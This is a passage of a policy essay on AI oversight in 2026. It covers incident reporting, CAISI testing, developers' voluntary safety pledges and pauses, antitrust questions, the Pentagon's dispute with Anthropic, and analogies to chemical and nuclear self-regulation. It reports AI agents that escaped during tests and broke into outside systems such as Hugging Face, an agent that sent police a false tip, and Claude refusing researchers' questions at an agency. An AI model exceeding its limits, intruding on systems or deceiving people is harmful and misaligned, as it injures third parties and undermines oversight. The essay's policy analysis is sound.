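The checks in the June order probably come too late to prevent incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. The agents responsible were taking a test inside OpenAI, and Anthropic's breaches also happened during tests. Developers run such tests to find out what a model can do, often well before they have anything to offer trusted partners. The order gives officials access to the finished model but leaves oversight of earlier work to the developer.

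Another limitation of the NSA's benchmark is that it tests whether a model can break into a system when asked to, whereas the companies' agents did so without being asked. A high score would have indicated that an escaped agent could do damage, but not how likely the agent was to escape.

There is no standard way to test how agents behave, even on simple tasks, according to Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by the Associated Press. He gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A test that checks only whether the booking exists will pass an agent that made a serious mistake along the way, so testers have to review every step it took. That is slow work for an office of CAISI's size. Some of the harm also falls outside computer security. In one recent case, an AI agent sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

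On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance on how developers should prepare for, respond to and report incidents in training and testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes it as the first government guidance of its kind. The guidance rightly focuses on training and testing, and it counts it as an incident when an agent significantly exceeds its limits without being told to, even if no one is hurt.

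### Two ways to read the record

Defenders of the voluntary approach can point out that companies disclosed a good deal without being forced to, and more than many firms disclose after being hit by ordinary hackers. OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack about a day after tracing the agents. It then published a technical report and let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate and publish their own findings. METR reported that about 700 agents joined the attack, an unflattering figure for OpenAI. Anthropic likewise named its own models as the cause of three breaches.

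Critics point out that the public learned of Anthropic's earliest breach at least three months after it happened. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI knew of its own part in it, and OpenAI might have taken longer to investigate if Hugging Face hadn't noticed the attack. The FTC opened its inquiry into AI companies over incidents that, by one account, they had not previously disclosed. The disclosed incidents also don't show how many others the companies missed or withheld.

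The critics have the stronger argument on Anthropic's case, but the reason depends on when Anthropic learned of the April breach, and that date is missing. If it knew in the spring, it waited months to tell the public. If it found out only in July, it disclosed quickly but had failed for months to notice that its model was inside someone else's system. A reporting deadline would fix the delay, while the failure to notice calls for better monitoring. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident could even reward the company for not looking very hard.

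The defenders are closer to the truth about OpenAI's July case. Most proposed deadlines, including the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours, would not have required OpenAI to act any faster than it did once it understood what had happened.

### What would close the gap, and the case against it

More money would help CAISI test more models in more depth, though the center would still see only what developers chose to show it. Members of both parties support an increase. In July, Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the center's funding to $100 million and said that the Hugging Face attack underscored the urgency of its work. Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, would have voted for the amendment, but Obernolte withdrew it because nobody could yet tell how much money the center needed.

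The government would need new legal powers to learn about the next escape from a training run. The most modest would require developers to report incidents, and versions of this requirement appear in some state laws and in the federal bills. A stronger one would let inspectors examine a developer's records and its internal models before the developer plans to release them. The strongest would let officials hold back a model that failed a test. CAISI would also need its own statute, one that barred the White House from removing its director because of a former employer.

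The usual objection is that testing would delay releases, and it has some merit as an argument against letting the government hold back a model. The industry thought 90 days was too long even for a voluntary review. A compulsory test would also have to be a good one, and Kapoor's example suggests that good tests for agents are still some way off. If officials had to pass or fail models using a poor test, they would block some harmless models and approve some dangerous ones.

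A second objection is that enforcement powers would make developers less candid with CAISI. Developers now give it models with the safeguards removed, and they can be this open partly because nothing CAISI finds can stop a launch. If CAISI could block a model or fine the company, lawyers would start to decide what the testers saw. Wider access to models without safeguards would also increase the risk of theft.

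The administration might also use a power over model releases unevenly, for political reasons. It removed CAISI's director after four days because of his ties to one company. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter favors executive discretion and secrecy. Giving the same officials more power without reducing the secrecy would make that problem worse.

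Some people would have private evaluators do the testing instead. Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have both promoted outside testing firms, which can hire quickly and pay well. But a company can limit what its evaluator sees and can end the arrangement, which is the problem government testing was supposed to solve. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what role is left for government testing if companies are also told to find their own evaluators. The government could check the evaluators, as an inspector of auditors does, which would take fewer people than testing every model.

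These objections are much weaker against a duty to report incidents, which wouldn't delay releases or require a copy of the model, and would give officials little chance to play favorites. The concern about candor remains, because a company that expects a fine may define an incident as narrowly as it can. Aviation partly addresses this problem by letting American pilots report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports within ten days. CAISI could take such reports from AI developers if Congress kept the power to punish with another agency.

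## What makes companies keep or drop a commitment that no law enforces

Companies tend to keep a voluntary commitment as long as breaking it would hurt them more than keeping it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development, partly because it feared falling behind less careful rivals. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work after their agents broke into other organizations' systems, though mostly no earlier promise clearly required them to stop. The Pentagon penalized Anthropic for insisting on limits to military use of its models.

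### Anthropic's promise to pause

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, tied safeguards to what a model could do. For example, a model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons needed a set of protections called ASL-3. Anthropic promised that if it couldn't yet protect such a model and was training another at least as capable, it would "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

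Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, commits the company to delay in only two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model, it will delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with comparable models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies when a careless rival is level with Anthropic or close behind. Both are also limited to "highly capable" models, a term the February text linked to fitting two years of AI progress into one.

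Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. It argued that if one paused while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic (2026) added that it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for action by others. It also complained of an "anti-regulatory political climate" and argued that no company could meet some of the higher security levels alone.

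Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some concluded that no developer's safety commitments are worth anything. GovAI, a research organization, confirms in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company dropped its pause commitment but stresses that it did not lower any existing safeguard.

A footnote in Anthropic's old policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. But Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before its own exception applied. The critics are right that the public lost something it had reason to count on. The change is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous.

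Anthropic says its old policy influenced the company's actions. To meet the ASL-3 standard, it built filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it turned on the full set of protections in May 2025. Anthropic says the cost of those safeguards was reasonable, but it dropped the part of the policy that could have become much more expensive.

After readers questioned the new wording, Anthropic (2026) said in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the two commitments don't cover. This describes an intention, so an outsider could hardly show that Anthropic had broken it.

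### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its own framework saying it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

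OpenAI's safeguards stay in place until it confirms that a rival has been careless, while Anthropic's commitment to match its rivals applies only when it has strong evidence that they have been careful. Developers know little about each other's unreleased models, so how the two companies treat doubt could determine what they do in many cases. OpenAI's rule is safer, although OpenAI alone judges whether its conditions are met.

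Axios reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that OpenAI planned to revise its rules, and a new version may not keep the clause.

Both companies also publish separate documents about their legal duties. OpenAI says its legal document covers specific regulatory obligations, while its main framework includes practices that go beyond the law. California can penalize a company for ignoring the framework it publishes under SB 53. SB 53 may not cover a promise that appears only in the voluntary document, so a company could drop it with less legal risk.

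### Why waiting alone is costly

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a model that needs three more months of safety work. Each can wait or release its model now. The table shows what each company gains, in made-up points.

| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A releases now | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B waits, A gets 4 points by releasing and 3 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 1 by waiting. A does better by releasing in either case, and so does B. So both release and get 2 points each, although each would get 3 if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise from A alone doesn't help, because B can still release and collect 4 points.

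A shared promise can help if the companies face the same choice with each new model, but only if each can quickly check whether the others are keeping it. Suppose two companies each wait until they notice that the other has cheated. For each model, a company gets 3 points if both wait, 4 if it cheats while the other waits, and 2 if neither waits. Over ten models, a company earns 30 points if both keep the promise. A company that cheats from the start earns 22 if its rival notices after one model, but 32 if the rival takes six models to notice.

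Companies will also keep a commitment only if they expect the competition to continue. A developer that thinks the next model will decide the race has nothing to lose later, so it would release that model even if everyone noticed the breach immediately. Developers who expect AI to start improving itself rapidly may believe this.

### The request for antitrust protection

The Sherman Act bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by competitors to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that an agreement to slow AI development could count as restricting output or innovation. Existing legal protection for joint research covers only part of the problem.

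*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) explains that Dario Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver in his September essay so that competing developers could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Sam Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Eight days after the essay, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Their complaint relies on public statements to allege that the companies agreed to slow AI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (ABC15, 2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers. It is unclear how far the case has progressed. Praising a rival's essay is weak evidence of a secret deal, but the plaintiffs can also use Altman's remark about not waiting.

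Reports differ on how broad an antitrust exemption the companies want. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes a narrow waiver for joint work on safety and reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies fear it would strengthen the largest developers. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown.

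Antitrust officials from both parties are skeptical of an antitrust exemption for cooperation on AI safety. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, offered to meet any developer with a concern. He also mentioned a 2014 policy that lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks with little antitrust risk.

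Kanter's answer works for sharing test methods or warnings about a new jailbreak. It works less well for agreements on when to release a model, which the 2014 policy doesn't clearly cover and which would do the most to change the choice in the table. Developers could instead agree on a test that every model should pass, while each company sets its own release dates. The Justice Department can review such plans in advance, though its approval wouldn't stop private lawsuits. A federal law requiring the test would avoid most of the antitrust risk, because each company would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with its competitors.

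### When developers stopped anyway

The made-up points leave out any harm to the developer from releasing an unsafe model. If the developer expects lawsuits, lost customers or political trouble to take away more than one point, waiting becomes the better choice whatever its rival does. Several decisions in 2026 look like examples of this.

In early August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its framework. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according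 to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

In late September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, Press Trust of India reported. The company told the Associated Press that it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Soon afterward, it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, as it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on 31 August.

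| Decision | Did an earlier promise require it? | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: pause in Astra work without stronger controls | Probably, because its framework calls for safeguards during development at the "critical" level | Apparently; OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September |
| OpenAI: pause in some reinforcement learning | Not clearly | Yes, after two weeks |
| OpenAI: delay of its largest planned run | Not clearly | Yes, on 28 August |
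| OpenAI: September pause for its most capable models | Not clearly | Unclear |
| OpenAI: shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Not clearly | Unclear |
| Anthropic: halt to external cyber evaluations | Not clearly | Unclear |
| Anthropic: pause in higher-risk training environments | Not clearly | Apparently, after several weeks |

OpenAI stopped important work at least twice without a law or formal agreement requiring it, while competitors were releasing new models. These decisions count against the strongest form of the argument about rivals, which is that no company can slow development alone without help from regulators. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested this early in the year, Semafor reported.

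The companies may instead have been protecting themselves. Their agents had broken into real organizations, the FTC was investigating, and another attack could have brought lawsuits or worse. The August pauses were also short. Self-protection is a harder explanation for the shelved release because OpenAI gave up a planned launch, although a model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product. Whatever their motive, the pauses show that developers will stop for a danger that could soon hurt their own business. They are weaker evidence that developers would stop for dangers that would mostly harm other people or appear years later.

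### Pledges to admit outside evaluators

Amodei's essay proposed embedding independent evaluators in AI companies. As Holland & Knight describes it, organizations such as METR would receive ongoing, employee-like access to a developer's systems, training and safety practices. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step without waiting for anyone else, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Musk posted "Dario is right", but his post did not commit his company to doing the same.

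No earlier promise clearly required either pledge. Anthropic's framework called for outside review of its risk reports only under certain conditions, which the company said in February its models didn't yet meet. The pledges show how competition can raise a standard. Altman could match Amodei's offer in public without negotiating a deal, and a company that refused would look as if it had something to hide.

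Embedded evaluators could also observe training, when some of the agents escaped, and so reveal a broken promise sooner. But an evaluator that depends on a few AI companies for its income has a reason to judge them leniently. Anthropic's framework rules out reviewers whose success depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. It is unclear whether evaluators had started work at Anthropic or OpenAI by early December.

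### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but talks about how the military could use its Claude models later failed (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose.

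On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two federal laws. The designation let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. Officials normally use the label for companies tied to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

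Anthropic sued in two courts and won in one. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the designation under the first law was unlawful and that officials had retaliated against the company for its public statements. She permanently blocked that designation. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

The results differ partly because the laws differ. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the second covers "any person". The appeals court held that the second law doesn't require malicious intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied on evidence that Claude had refused to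 answer researchers' questions at one agency. It also relied on Anthropic's objection that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The majority accepted the department's concern that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent.

Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably take the case, citing three major cases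 since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favored the executive branch (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The second designation remains in force until a court or the department changes it.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, defended the designation on CNBC on 20 November. He pointed out that many Pentagon suppliers develop weapons, which Anthropic's terms forbid. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to restrict what other contractors use, at least for work unrelated to weapons or surveillance. According to Freedom Bunker, the military also used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had failed, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they are unreliable.

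Anthropic kept its restrictions and could afford to do so because the contract was worth only about 0.01% of the company's value when it listed its shares in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A small developer that depended on military work would have found the same promise much harder to keep. The ruling could affect such companies too. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the government could use the law against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

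### Whether a promise to the government is voluntary

Amodei signed the White House accord four days after the appeals court ruled against his company, Anthropic. There is no evidence that the ruling influenced him, and he had already called for outside scrutiny of developers. But the Commerce Department's June restriction, which led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5, had given the company a reason to stay on good terms with the administration. Michael, who defends the Pentagon's designation, also helps lead the task force that oversees the accord.

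The accord is legally voluntary, and Microsoft and Amazon appear to have suffered no penalty for staying out. But a company that sells to the government and fears its regulators has less freedom to refuse. This pressure can strengthen a safety promise, since breaking it would annoy a powerful customer. It can also work against safety, as it did when the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on autonomous weapons. A promise that depends on official goodwill therefore becomes less reliable if officials lose interest in it.

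### What happened in the chemical and nuclear industries

A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The American chemical industry's main trade association responded a few years later with a program called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. At first, the association required no outside inspections and had no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

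Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used federal data on toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 to compare members with other chemical companies, allowing for the size and type of each plant. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. After the program began, members reduced their relative pollution more slowly than nonmembers did. The comparison gives no sign that the program worked, though it wasn't a controlled experiment and members differed from other companies in many ways. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult without explicit penalties.

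Two 2013 studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger complicate this result. They found that members' plants polluted more than similar plants owned by non-members but had fewer accidents. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the owner's property and makes the news, while most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbors. The AI pauses of 2026 fit the same pattern.

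Nuclear operators organized stricter checks after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. That year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and every company running a commercial reactor joined. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. The grades are confidential, but the institute shares them with the industry's chief executives. A bad grade can raise a plant's insurance costs, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down an unsafe plant.

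American reactors became much more reliable, going from under 60% of their maximum output in 1980 to about 90% by the early 2000s. Federal regulation also became stricter after the accident, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from peer inspection. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees argued that the institute's pressure worked partly because the regulator backed it.

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear peer inspection | White House accord |
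|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the whole industry | No | Yes | No, six companies |
| Common standard | Yes, in general terms | Yes, in detail | Not yet |
| Outside inspection | Not required | Yes, by the institute and other operators | Yes, by an auditor the company hires |
| Competitors see the results | No | Yes, at executive level | Not promised |
| Cost of a bad result | No explicit penalty | Higher insurance costs and pressure from peers | None in the text |
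| Regulator with power to stop operations | For some hazards | Yes | No general power over frontier models |

The accord's signatories could copy some of the nuclear model without new legislation. At the regular meetings they already plan, they could compare audit results against a common standard, and they could invite engineers from other companies to join each audit. Trade secrets would make this harder than it was for the nuclear operators. Most of them were local monopolies and could admit a weakness to another company without losing customers to it, whereas OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete for the same customers.
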